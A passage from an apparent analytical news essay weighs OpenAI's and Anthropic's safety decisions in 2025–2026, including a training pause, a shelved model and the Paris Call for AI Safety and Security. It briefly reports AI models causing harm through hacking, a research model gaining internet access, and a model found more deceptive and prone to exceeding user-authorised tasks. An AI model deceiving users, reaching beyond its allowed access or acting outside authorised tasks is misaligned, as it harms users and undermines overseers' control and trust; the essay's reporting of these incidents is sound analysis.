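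The accidents weaken the companies' safety claims but support their warnings. Anthropic, which says it puts safety first, made an elementary mistake, but the models also did something that sceptics might have dismissed as a sales story. On an FAZ podcast in May 2025, Holger Hoos, an AI professor in Aachen, stressed the risk that people would give AI tasks it could not yet handle well, whereas the models in these tests caused harm because they were good at hacking.

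OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, a step that Anthropic had only proposed. OpenAI's November 2026 post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, explained that the pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It lasted only eleven days, but OpenAI acted alone and stopped work on the models that mattered most to its position. It now trains such models without live internet access.

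OpenAI also had a good commercial reason to pause. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and another attack like the one on Hugging Face could have led to lawsuits and stricter laws. A sensible business would have paused for this reason alone. The halt shows that OpenAI will accept a small loss to deal with a specific danger in its own laboratory. It does not settle whether the company would stop for months over a danger that had not yet appeared, or whether anyone outside the company should have a say in the decision.

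On 28 September, during the pause, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

OpenAI gave up more with this decision than it would have with a statement, since it had already paid to develop the model and gave its competitors several weeks to respond while it had no new release. It limited the loss by releasing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. But customers who let AI work on their files and accounts don't want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. Safety and product quality largely coincide here, so the decision can't show which OpenAI would choose if they conflicted.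 A model that pleased its customers while endangering other people would be a harder test. GPT-6.1 Astra also failed a standard that OpenAI had set itself and could lower.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not. According to The Next Web, a technology news site, the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and a safety group complained that it was too weak.

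Signing required little of OpenAI and Anthropic. The alerts may prove the most demanding part, because a company that reports its accidents gives competitors and regulators something to use against it, as both companies had learned in the summer. On testing, the words "where appropriate" leave open who decides when a test is needed, who carries it out, and what happens if a model fails.

Google and Meta's decision not to sign doesn't show that they care less about safety. They may have wanted to avoid new obligations, or seen no value in such loose ones, and the American government had not signed either. Signing is also weak evidence of how much OpenAI and Anthropic care, because both gain more from a reputation for caution than an advertising company does. A better test will be whether a signatory reports a serious accident that nobody outside the company has noticed.
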